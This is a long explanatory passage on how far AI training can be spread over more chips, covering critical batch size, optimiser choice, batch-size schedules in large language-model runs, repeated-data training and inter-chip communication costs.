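They tuned every batch size separately. For most workloads they ran 100 trials per batch size, varying the learning rate, the momentum (which controls how much of the previous updates carries over into the next) and, where relevant, the learning-rate schedule. If the best trial lay at the edge of the search range, they searched again with a new range. They then took the trial that reached a target error on held-out data in the fewest steps.

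All the workloads showed the same pattern. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps, which Shallue and colleagues call perfect scaling. Returns then diminished, and each doubling cut the number of steps by less than half. Eventually, increasing the batch size further saved no more steps.

Perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 for some workloads and 8,192 for others, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536. These limits depended heavily on the model. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than VGG-11, an older network. The size of the data set had no consistent effect. Perfect scaling ended at a smaller batch size with a random half of the ImageNet images than with all of them, but this didn't happen with half of the categories, which left about as many images.

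These results also help interpret the ImageNet records. Shallue and colleagues found that the best learning rate did not reliably follow any simple rule, including the linear one that Facebook used for its larger batches. Fixing the number of epochs also put large batches at a disadvantage, because it ruled out processing more data to save steps. Facebook's limit of about 8,000 images applied to runs of 90 epochs, so a larger batch might have matched the accuracy with more epochs while still taking fewer steps.

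The method also has weaknesses, because Shallue and colleagues chose the search ranges by hand and the best result from 100 trials depends partly on luck.

Papers also define "critical batch size" differently, as *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) points out. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) defines it as the batch size that minimises the total number of gradient calculations. On McCandlish and colleagues' curve, that would be the smallest possible batch. Critical batch sizes from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

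### Assumptions that can fail

The derivation finds the best single step, but choosing the best step each time does not always produce the best training run. McCandlish and colleagues report that when training follows a nearly exact gradient and uses the best step length each time, the loss drops quickly for a few steps and then hardly changes. They attribute this to the parameters bouncing back and forth in the few directions where the loss is steepest.

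The theory also assumes a well-chosen learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues lowered the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 partway through a run, the measured noise scale rose 16-fold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. A learning rate that is too low therefore makes large batches look more useful than they are. The derivation also covers only training loss, not performance on new data.

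Later work on language models found the simplified noise scale less reliable. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill and colleagues objected to its strong assumptions and measured the critical batch size directly. They continued training from a saved state of a model with several batch sizes, adjusting the learning rate for each, and defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss soon matched that of the smaller batches. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), they found that the simplified noise scale could underestimate the critical batch size by orders of magnitude and could follow a different trend.

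But their method depends on the rule for adjusting the learning rate. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tried 216 combinations of such rules on a language model trained with the optimiser Muon, and 648 on an image model. The best combination differed between the two models and between batch sizes. A limit measured with one fixed rule may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of rule.

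### Does the minimum number of steps belong to the task?

In the worked example, the run needs at least 100,000 steps, however many chips are used. A two-parameter example shows that this minimum depends on the optimiser, so the task alone does not determine how fast an AI system could gain the ability.

Let the loss be ½(100x² + y²), and start at x = y = 1. The gradients have no noise, so larger batches can't help. The loss curves 100 times as steeply in x as in y. The learning rate has to stay below 0.02 to keep x from overshooting by more at every step, so y covers less than 2% of its remaining distance to the minimum per step. With the best fixed rate, plain gradient descent takes about 230 steps to bring both parameters within 1% of their starting distance from the minimum. An optimiser that divides each gradient by the curvature in its direction gets there in one step.

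Such rescaling is called preconditioning. By making larger moves in the shallow directions, it also magnifies the noise there. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) analysed a larger version of this example with noisy gradients. They showed that preconditioning speeds up learning but raises the level at which noise stops further progress, and that a larger batch lowers that level. They concluded that preconditioned optimisers should be able to use larger batches.

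Their experiments with real networks agreed. K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates curvature in some detail, had the largest critical batch size in every case. Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, generally came next, followed by gradient descent with momentum and then without it. Shallue and colleagues had already found that momentum raised the batch size at which perfect scaling ended from 16 to 256 for a small image model.

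*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) tested how far curvature information could reduce the number of training steps. The language model had 150 million parameters, and the batches were so large that enlarging them further saved almost no steps. The Gauss-Newton method, which uses a close approximation of the full curvature, reached the target loss in 54 steps. SOAP, a practical optimiser with a cruder approximation, took 292 steps, and Muon took about 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton.

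The 54 Gauss-Newton steps do not mean a shorter run, because Abreu and colleagues found each one by running a long series of ordinary Muon steps on a simplified version of the loss. Their batch sizes imply about 1,800 of these inner steps for each outer one, or nearly 100,000 in all. Each inner step had to wait for the one before, so the chain of dependent operations was far longer than SOAP's.

Results for the same model with a slightly easier target better indicate what optimisers can do in practice. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, the number of steps levelled off at a batch of about 4 million tokens. With SOAP and Muon, it kept falling up to about 12 million, though by less and less. Neither SOAP nor Muon needs a long inner run, so here changing the optimiser did raise the limit on useful chips.

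The best optimiser depends on the batch size. Dang and colleagues tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it came third, behind Shampoo, a related method. In another experiment they made the batch 16 times larger partway through training, which slowed learning. Keeping the small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of roughly 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the resulting gap in loss. Doing the same in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. Much of the short-term slowdown from a large batch thus came from how the optimiser handled a few steep directions, which a better optimiser might fix.

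### Problems that no amount of parallelism can shorten

Some problems need sequential steps however good the optimiser is. In 1994 the mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski studied algorithms that search for the lowest point of a convex function, which is shaped like a bowl. In each round, the algorithm can compute the gradient at many points at once, but it needs the results before it can choose the next points. The number of rounds is the depth of the computation, and the total number of gradients computed is its work.

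Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, proved a result similar to Nemirovski's for a different measure of distance. For some functions of d variables, an algorithm that makes a very large number of queries per round (any fixed power of d) does no better than one that makes a single query per round, for up to about d^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended this to about √d rounds. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) covers other measures of distance, and contrasts these problems with the many classical ones that parallel computers solve in very few rounds. One such classical problem is adding up a list of numbers, which can be done in pairs.

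The proofs use functions built from hidden random directions. In a space with very many dimensions, almost any point the algorithm tries is nearly perpendicular to all the directions it has not yet found. The functions are designed so that each round then reveals at most one new direction. Finding 100 directions therefore takes at least 100 rounds, however many points the algorithm tries in each.

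When gradient descent needs more than about √d rounds, where d is the number of variables, parallelism does reduce the number of rounds, but it requires far more gradient calculations. For a million variables and an error of 0.01, gradient descent needs about 10,000 rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Bubeck and colleagues' parallel method needs about 2,200, but it calculates roughly two billion times as many gradients.

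These theorems concern worst-case convex functions, which mathematicians constructed to hide information and which have sharp kinks where the gradient jumps. A neural network's loss is neither convex nor designed to hide information. The theorems also cover fewer rounds than a large training run has steps. For 671 billion variables, the number of parameters in DeepSeek-V3, √d is about 820,000. With the constants and logarithms included, and one question per variable in each round, Bubeck and colleagues' theorem applies to little more than a thousand rounds. The theorem proves that some problems have a minimum depth for every algorithm, but it doesn't establish a minimum for learning language or Go.

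### How this changes premise 2

Premise 2 is that more or fewer chips can share a training computation without changing its result. But the ImageNet runs showed that using many more chips efficiently usually means enlarging the batch, which changes the computation and increases its size. On McCandlish and colleagues' curve, training takes 25% more data than the minimum at a quarter of the critical batch size, 100% more at the critical batch size, and 400% more at four times the critical batch size.

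The premise therefore has to be weakened. Up to around the critical batch size, more chips can produce an equally good model in less time with a moderate amount of extra compute. This still shows that the hours aren't intrinsic to the gain, but more chips can't reduce them indefinitely. In the worked example, using fewer chips could stretch the run from 5.8 days to years, but larger batches could never bring it below 28 hours. That minimum isn't intrinsic either, because it is based on one second per step and an optimiser that needs 100,000 steps. Faster steps or a better optimiser would lower it, and nobody knows how few steps the best possible optimiser would need.

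## How far language-model pretraining can be spread over more chips

The worked example in the last section assumed a language model with a fixed critical batch size of 4 million tokens. In real pretraining, the critical batch size grows with the amount of text in the run, so larger runs can use more chips, but it grows more slowly than the text does.

### More data allows larger batches

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the effect of data from that of model size. They trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, using batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens each. They set each model's target loss by training it with a batch of 256 sequences on about 20 tokens per parameter, then counted the steps it needed to reach that loss with other batch sizes. After warmup they kept the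 learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the parameters, so a run could continue until it reached the target.

They define the critical batch size as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling predicts. This is stricter than McCandlish and colleagues' definition, which allows 100% more steps. On the McCandlish curve, training needs 20% more steps at about a fifth of the critical batch size defined there.

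When the model and the data grew together, the critical batch size rose from about 0.38 million tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. Zhang and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. With the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens, models of 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters had almost the same critical batch size. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, increasing the data raised the critical batch size about as much as increasing both had. In their fits, the critical batch size grows as the 0.47th power of training tokens but only as the 0.087th power of model size, so doubling the data raises it by 39% and doubling the model raises it by 6%.

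The number of steps is the number of tokens, D, divided by the batch size. At the critical batch size, leaving out the constant 20%, this gives

steps ∝ D ÷ D^0.47 = D^0.53

Ten times the data thus allows a batch about 3 times as large, but takes 3.4 times as many steps. If the model also has ten times as many parameters, the compute rises 100-fold while the steps rise only 3.4-fold. Most of the extra work can therefore go to extra chips, as long as they can finish a step of the larger model in about the same time as a step of the smaller one.

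### One trillion and fifteen trillion tokens

The fitted formula for the critical batch size B is B = 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the amount of training data. A caption in the paper gives D in billions of tokens, which would make B about 200 sequences for 100 billion tokens, but the table under the caption lists 4,973. If D is in millions of tokens and B is in sequences of 512 tokens, the formula gives 5,129, within about 3% of the listed value. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same formula with both quantities in tokens, which happens to give similar results, with batches 29% larger than when D is in millions of tokens and B is in sequences.

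| | 1 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical batch size (tokens) | 7.7 million | 28 million | 3.6 |
| Steps with perfect scaling | 129,000 | 542,000 | 4.2 |
| Steps with the 20% overhead | 155,000 | 650,000 | 4.2 |

The longest runs used in the fit had about 25 billion tokens, so the two columns extrapolate about 40 and 600 times beyond the data. Zhang and colleagues also fitted formulas for other overhead tolerances. At 15 trillion tokens, these formulas give a largest acceptable batch of 29 million tokens for a 10% overhead but only 22 million for a 50% overhead. Accepting more overhead cannot make the largest acceptable batch smaller, so at least one of the formulas must be wrong at that scale.

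DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with batches of up to 63 million tokens, more than twice the extrapolated limit. If the 20% formula were right, DeepSeek would have used nearly 50% more data than the minimum needed for the loss it reached, in order to finish in about 235,000 steps. Nobody outside the company can check this, because checking would require a second run with smaller batches.

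### Measuring the limit partway through a run

*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, by Merrill and colleagues, introduced a method that continues training from a saved state with several batch sizes. This takes much less compute than repeatedly training to a target loss. Each continued run lasted 2 billion tokens, and the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size. A larger batch size was acceptable if its final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of every smaller one.

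They applied this to OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In both, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The sevenfold difference in model size had little effect, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B three times to test whether a run should enlarge its batch as the limit rises. Each run used 608 billion tokens, plus a final stage of 50 billion in which the learning rate fell to zero. One run began with 1,024 sequences per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The other two kept the batch size fixed.

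| Sequences per batch | Steps saved | Loss after the main stage | Final loss | Final loss on answers to test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.606 | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.589 | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.596 | 2.551 | 1.019 |

The growing-batch run took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a slightly lower training loss. But the evidence that the batch needed to grow is weak. The run that used the large batch throughout took 75% fewer steps, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run's, well within the 0.01 tolerance Merrill and colleagues used for their branches. The last column, which shows how well the model predicts correct answers to multiple-choice and similar questions, gives a better reason to start small. The large-batch run did worst on this measure, and the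 growing-batch run did slightly worse than the small-batch run. With one run per schedule, it's hard to know how much of these differences is chance.

The saving is also larger for longer runs, because the early, small-batch stages make up less of the training. OLMo 1B was originally trained on 4 trillion tokens. With the same two doublings, a run of that length would take about 70% fewer steps than with batches of 1,024 sequences throughout. The team would need up to four times as many chips to turn the saved steps into saved time.

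### Batch schedules for large models

Companies that train large models also increase the batch size during training. *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists three published schedules. The last column of the table shows how many steps a run of 15 trillion tokens would take at each schedule's final batch size.

| Model | Batch size in tokens | Final ÷ first | Steps for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
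| Llama 3 | 4 million → 8 million → 16 million | 4 | 940,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.6 million → 62.9 million | 5 | 240,000 |
| MiniMax-01 | 16 million → 32 million → 64 million → 128 million | 8 | 120,000 |

DeepSeek increased its batch size over the first 469 billion tokens, about 3% of the run. If the increase was steady, starting with smaller batches added about 7,500 steps, or 3%, so it lengthened training only slightly.

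The final batch sizes differ by a factor of eight. Lyu and colleagues describe the schedules as hand-tuned for each model, so none of them measures the largest batch that would have worked. But the schedules show that companies have trained large models with batches several times the 17 million tokens at which the OLMo measurements levelled off.

A batch that is too large can make a training run take longer as well as waste computation. Lyu and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to a fixed loss on 256 GPUs. With the settings that processed the most tokens per second, training took 299 hours. A second run used settings chosen for both speed and learning per token. It processed 29% fewer tokens per second but finished in 195 hours, because it needed about 41 billion tokens instead of 89 billion. The two runs also divided the model among the GPUs differently, so batch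 size was not the only change.

### Is the smallest batch always the most efficient?

On McCandlish and colleagues' curve, the smallest possible batch uses the least data. Two papers from 2026 dispute this.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theory fails under warmup-stable-decay, a learning-rate schedule that many companies now use. The learning rate rises at the start, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end, whereas the older cosine schedule lowers it gradually throughout. Zhou and colleagues trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, and compared the runs during the constant phase. Smaller batches at first needed less data to reach a given loss, but the loss curves later crossed, and larger batches then needed less.

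The derivation in the previous section chose the best step size for each batch. Here the step size is fixed, so the penalty from noise can outweigh the gain when the batch is small. Under Zhou and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, the loss keeps falling only if

batch size > ½ × learning rate × noise scale

Because the noise scale rises during training, training with a small batch eventually stops making progress. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the critical batch size with two batch sizes: the smallest that can reach a given loss, and the one that reaches it with the least data. Both rose as the target loss fell.

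However, they list as a limitation that they used the same learning rate, 0.0006, for every batch size in these runs. By their own inequality, halving the learning rate would halve the smallest workable batch, so the crossing may be partly due to a learning rate that was too high for the small batches. Zhang and colleagues also held the learning rate constant after warmup, but they averaged the parameters before testing them, which removes much of the noise, and small batches remained efficient. The theory therefore fails for the constant phase at one learning rate, but it may still hold for a whole run that ends with a low learning rate.

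Zhou and colleagues also tried raising the batch from 2 million to 6 million tokens in four stages of 125 billion tokens. Two larger models did better on this schedule than with a fixed batch of 4 million, but the schedule didn't shorten the run, because it takes about 12% more steps to cover the 500 billion tokens. The advantage nearly disappeared when they reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small.

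Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, starts from runs in which every batch size had its own tuned learning rate. The main data set, published by Li and colleagues in 2025, contains roughly 3,000 runs and took nearly a million GPU-hours to produce. Schaipp fits the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

where N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. The other letters are constants to be fitted. Since M times K is the total number of tokens, D, a larger batch reduces the third term but raises the fourth. The two effects balance at a best batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, which doesn't depend on the size of the model.

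This best batch size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, so it needn't equal the critical batch size. Both limit how many chips are worth using. Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of 4 million tokens for a 1-trillion-token run and 19 million for a 15-trillion-token run. A law that Schaipp derives from DeepSeek's 2024 formulas gives 16 million and 100 million for the same runs. DeepSeek used 63 million for DeepSeek-V3, which is between the values from the two laws.

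The exact best batch size matters less than this spread suggests. Schaipp estimates that batch sizes from about half to twice the best size waste at most 5% of the compute. A team could therefore use about twice the best size and halve the number of steps while wasting little compute.

Schaipp's law also reproduces the main result of Zhang and colleagues. When Schaipp used it to calculate how many steps each batch size needs to reach a target loss, the curve hardly changed with model size but changed considerably with the amount of data. Von Rütte and colleagues, whose formula Schaipp also discusses, adapted McCandlish and colleagues' curve instead:

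((K/Kₘᵢₙ)^α − 1)((b/bₘᵢₙ)^α − 1) = 1

Here b is the batch size. Reaching a target loss requires both a minimum number of steps and a minimum batch size. Training uses the least data when the batch size is 2^(1/α) times its minimum, or twice the minimum when α = 1.

The constant E in Schaipp's law came out at about zero on the main data set. That would mean a large enough model with enough training could predict text perfectly, but real text is partly unpredictable. The law also predicted losses poorly for the smallest and largest amounts of data, so Schaipp had to fit separate curves to estimate the fourfold range.

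The main disagreement affecting the length of future runs is how fast the useful batch grows with the amount of training data. If the data increased 100-fold, the number of steps would rise about 11-fold under Zhang and colleagues' law and 7-fold under Schaipp's. If the useful batch stopped growing at a fixed size, as the OLMo measurements might suggest, the number of steps would rise 100-fold. The large batches in the DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-01 schedules make it unlikely that a fixed limit of 17 million tokens applies to all models.

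### Repeated data and a run of 22.6 years

All these results assume that the model sees fresh text throughout. But high-quality human writing is limited, and a company that runs short can train on the same text many times. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that this repetition makes large batches much less useful.

Min trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a fixed pool of 1 billion tokens, with batches of 16 to 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data. A batch of 64 sequences worked best for all three models. The table shows the largest model's loss on held-out text.

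| Steps | Batch of 512 sequences | Batch of 64 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 3,815 | 3.124 (8 passes) | 3.397 (1 pass) |
| 5,722 | 3.198 (12 passes) | – |
| 15,259 | – | 3.108 (4 passes) |
| 76,294 | – | 2.977 (20 passes) |

For the same number of steps, the large batch is far better, because the model sees eight times as much text. After eight passes, though, the large-batch model overfits, and its loss on new text starts to rise while its loss on the training text keeps falling. With the small batch, noise in the gradients appears to slow the overfitting, so further passes continue to help.

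With fresh data, a team can use a batch above the critical size and still reach the same loss by processing more text. In Min's runs, the large batch never reached a loss of 2.977, and more passes over the data raised the loss. Premise 2 fails more strongly here than before, because extra compute doesn't make up for the larger batch.

To see what this would mean for a large model, Min extrapolated to 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. The calculation goes as follows:

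- Min fitted curves to the loss after each number of passes, for three model sizes and three data pools of up to 3 billion tokens. For each of the nine combinations, Min took the first pass at which the fitted loss was within 0.001 of its minimum.
- A power law through those nine values gives 214 passes for the large model.
- A similar law for the best batch size, fitted to twelve observations, gives 1,536 sequences, or 6.3 million tokens.
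- The 2,140 trillion tokens in 214 passes, divided by 6.3 million tokens per step, make 340 million steps.
- At an estimated 2.1 seconds per step, the run takes 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 GPUs.

Min calls the result illustrative. The model is 47 times as large as any in the experiments, and the data pool is more than 3,000 times as large. The law for the number of passes fits its nine points almost perfectly, but those points come from fitted curves rather than direct measurements. The law for batch size fits much worse, with a typical error of 29%.

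Together, the two laws imply that the number of steps grows as the 1.15th power of the amount of unique text, compared with an exponent of 0.53 in Zhang and colleagues' results with fresh data. Larger pools of text allow larger batches here too, but they also make more passes worthwhile, and the extra passes add more steps than the larger batches remove. A single pass through the 10 trillion tokens at the same batch size would take only 39 days.

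### Why more chips do not remove the 22.6 years

Large companies already have far more than 6,144 GPUs. Min cites reports that xAI used about 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3. But each copy of the model in the hypothetical run already handles just one sequence per step, so data parallelism can't use more GPUs without a larger batch, which leads to a worse model.

The other option is to split each copy of the model among more GPUs, so that every step finishes sooner. Min simulated this for a 70-billion-parameter model with a batch of 1,024 sequences. Going from 4,096 GPUs to 32,768 cut the time per step from 2.10 to 0.56 seconds, a 3.75-fold speed-up from eight times as many GPUs. Doubling the number to 65,536 raised the time per step slightly, to 0.59 seconds, because of communication and other overheads. If the 3.75-fold speed-up applied to the 22.6-year run, it would take about six years on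 some 49,000 GPUs.

Min also tried to keep the benefits of small-batch noise while using many chips. Adding noise to large-batch gradients made training unstable. Shrinking the batch during the run didn't help, and neither did training several copies separately and merging them. The most promising method was DiLoCo, in which groups of chips each take many small-batch steps on their own before combining their results. It raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points but did not consistently lower the loss on new text.

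Changes to the training recipe helped more. Min cut the documents into new sequences on every pass, used the same parameters for the input and output token embeddings, and applied weight decay to those shared parameters. These changes shrank the gap in loss between batches of 512 and 64 sequences from 0.147 to 0.084 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and doubled the best batch size to 128 for the two smaller models. The penalty for using more chips depends partly on the recipe, as it did in the ImageNet runs.

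Min recommends that a team with a deadline jointly choose the number of passes, the batch size and the division of the model. A large batch is better when the deadline is short, because it processes more text in the available steps. With more time, a smaller batch is better, even if it leaves GPUs idle. In one comparison with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss when there was time for about 8,000 steps, but a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better when there was time for 32,000.

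A deadline may also limit the model less than the 22.6 years suggest, because the last passes reduce the loss only slightly. With the improved recipe and a batch of 64 sequences, the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.381 after one pass to 2.967 after 16 and 2.946 after 32. The second half of the run produced only about 5% of the improvement.

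## Time lost to communication between chips

Even when the batch is large enough to occupy more chips, the chips still have to exchange results, and adding chips doesn't reduce the time this takes as much as it reduces the time spent on arithmetic.

### What the chips exchange

In data parallelism, the chips have to combine their gradients before the next step to keep their copies of the model identical. Splitting the model itself also requires exchanges within each step. A chip then needs activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer, from other chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes a different pattern for each kind of parallelism:

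| Kind of parallelism | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step |
| Pipeline | Activations | At each boundary between groups of layers |
| Tensor | Partial results of matrix multiplications | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert | Activations on their way to and from the experts | In every block of layers |

### How all-reduce adds up the gradients

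The operation that combines the gradients is called all-reduce. Every machine starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. The machines can do this in several ways, which send the same amount of data in different numbers of rounds.

Suppose four servers each hold a gradient of 100 MB. In the ring method, each server cuts its gradient into four pieces of 25 MB. In every round, it passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After three rounds, each server has the finished total for one piece. The servers then pass the finished pieces around the ring in three more rounds. By the end, each server has sent six pieces, or 150 MB.

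In the halving and doubling method, the servers first pair up and swap 50 MB halves of the gradient, and each server adds up one half. Each then swaps a 25 MB quarter with a server from the other pair. Each server now has the finished total for a quarter of the gradient, and two more rounds repeat the swaps in reverse order to share the totals. Each server has again sent 150 MB, but in four rounds instead of six.

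With p servers and a gradient of b bytes, each server sends 2b(p − 1)/p bytes in both the ring method and the halving and doubling method. The ring method takes 2(p − 1) rounds, and halving and doubling takes 2·log₂(p) rounds.

| Servers | Data each server sends for a 100 MB gradient | Rounds, ring | Rounds, halving and doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 MB | 6 | 4 |
| 32 | 194 MB | 62 | 10 |
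| 1,024 | 200 MB | 2,046 | 20 |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show why the machines must exchange this much data. If p machines each hold one number, they must send at least p − 1 messages before any of them has the total. The other p − 1 machines then need at least one more message each, for a minimum of 2(p − 1) messages, or nearly two per machine. Network switches that do the additions can cut this traffic by about half.

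Goyal and colleagues used this arithmetic to check whether their network was fast enough for the one-hour ImageNet run. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters of four bytes each, so its gradient is about 100 MB and all-reduce moves about 200 MB per server. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes 120 milliseconds. Moving 200 MB in that time requires about 13 Gbit/s, which they raised to about 15 Gbit/s to cover overheads. Their servers had 50 Gbit/s connections, so the network was fast enough.

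The calculation assumes that the chips exchange gradients during the backward pass, which is possible because the gradient for one layer is ready while the chips are still computing the next. On 32 servers, the halving and doubling algorithm was three times as fast as the ring algorithm.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second, and latency is the delay before even the shortest message arrives. The time for one message is roughly

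latency + message size ÷ bandwidth

On a link with a bandwidth of 50 GB per second and a latency of 10 microseconds, a 100 MB message takes about 2 milliseconds, nearly all of it because of the limited bandwidth. A 10 KB message takes 10.2 microseconds, nearly all of it latency. Adding chips often means splitting the same data into more, smaller messages, so latency accounts for more of the communication time.

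Companies can buy more bandwidth. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a network in which links between groups of 3,072 GPUs had about 14% of full bandwidth. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta raised this to about 36% for Llama 4.

Latency is harder to improve. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre through glass fibre, and every switch on the way adds a delay. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings. Si and colleagues report that, compared with latency within a rack, latency in Meta's network is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings.

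When bandwidth is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. With the cube root, a cluster with eight times as many GPUs runs at half the utilisation, so training is still four times as fast. When latency is the bottleneck, the extra GPUs don't make training any faster.

### More chips on the same job

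During training, each copy of Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the Llama 3 family, occupied 128 GPUs. For most of the run, 128 copies split each batch of 16.8 million tokens. At the speed Meta reports, 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, a training step took about 6.2 seconds.

Each GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters. Meta sent gradients as four-byte numbers, and if the parameters took two bytes each, a GPU had to move roughly 19 GB per step. At the full speed of its 400 Gbit/s link, that takes 0.38 seconds. In the table, the batch size stays fixed as the number of model copies grows. The figures assume that the 6.2 seconds is spent entirely on arithmetic and that none of the data exchange overlaps with it.

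| GPUs | Sequences per copy | Arithmetic per step | Gradient exchange | Share of time spent on exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16 | 6.2 s | 0.38 s | 6% |
| 65,536 | 4 | 1.55 s | 0.38 s | 20% |
| 262,144 | 1 | 0.39 s | 0.38 s | 50% |

Each GPU sends as much as before but has less to compute, so sixteen times as many GPUs make a step only about 8.5 times as fast. Meta's real figures are for one doubling, from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384 with the same batch size. Speed per GPU fell from 430 trillion operations per second to 400 trillion, so the larger cluster was 1.86 times as fast.

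Smaller jobs lose efficiency at lower GPU counts. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch of 32 sequences, using the best way of dividing the work for each cluster size. Utilisation fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to less than 15% on 256, so sixteen times the hardware gave less than six times the speed. With 256 GPUs, each GPU did less than a hundredth of the arithmetic per step that each GPU did in Meta's run.

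Adding machines can slow down the training of a very small model. *Tula* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes and cluster sizes, reports that the image model MobileNetV3 took more than twice as long to go through its data on 16 machines as on eight.

Fernandez and colleagues also tested weak scaling, with two sequences per GPU at every cluster size. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, speed per GPU fell by 37%, while power use per GPU fell by only 6%. They used sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model and fetches the other parameters when it needs them. Fetching the parameters took longer on larger clusters, and beyond 128 GPUs it could no longer be completely overlapped with the arithmetic, so the GPUs had to wait.

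But much of that loss came from how they divided the work. When they added tensor parallelism on 2,048 GPUs, speed rose by 53%. If the two experiments are comparable, that brings speed per GPU back to about 96% of its level on 128 GPUs. A measured loss therefore applies to a particular setup, and engineers can sometimes recover most of it.

Utilisation figures from different chips are also hard to compare. Fernandez and colleagues measured 60% on Nvidia's A100 and 41% on the newer H100. The H100 does arithmetic about three times as fast, but its links between servers are only twice as fast. It still trained the model about 2.2 times as quickly as the A100. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on B300 GPUs, which is about 470 trillion operations per second per GPU. That is more than each of Meta's H100s achieved at 41%.

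Communication can take up a large part of each step in commercial training runs. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) covers five models that a company trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of step time for one model and up to 55% for another.

### The costs of splitting the model

When the batch size is fixed, the main alternative to adding copies of the model is to split it among more chips. Tensor parallelism reduces the time spent on each layer's arithmetic, but the chips must exchange partial results many times per step. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for large groups, using four times as many chips cuts each chip's arithmetic to a quarter but its traffic only to a half. Meta kept tensor parallelism within servers of eight GPUs, where the links are fastest.

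Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but some stages stand idle at the start and end of each step. To keep all the stages busy, engineers cut the batch into microbatches, which follow one another through the pipeline. With P stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is

(P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)

In a pipeline with 16 stages, the GPUs are idle 19% of the time with 64 microbatches and 48% of the time with 16. Adding copies of the model at a fixed batch size leaves fewer microbatches for each copy, so the idle share rises. One schedule reduces the idle time by sending each microbatch through the pipeline several times, through different layers each time. Another removes the idle time completely, but needs about twice the memory and at least 2P − 1 microbatches for P stages, or 31 for 16 stages.

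### How large a run can three months hold?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find out how large a training run can be if it has to finish within three months. For a given amount of compute, it works out the size of the model, the amount of data and the batch size. It then searches for the fastest way to divide the work among different numbers of GPUs. The main assumptions are:

- The model is a stack of matrix multiplications. Other operations, such as comparing tokens in the attention layers, take negligible time.
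- Training uses 20 tokens per parameter.
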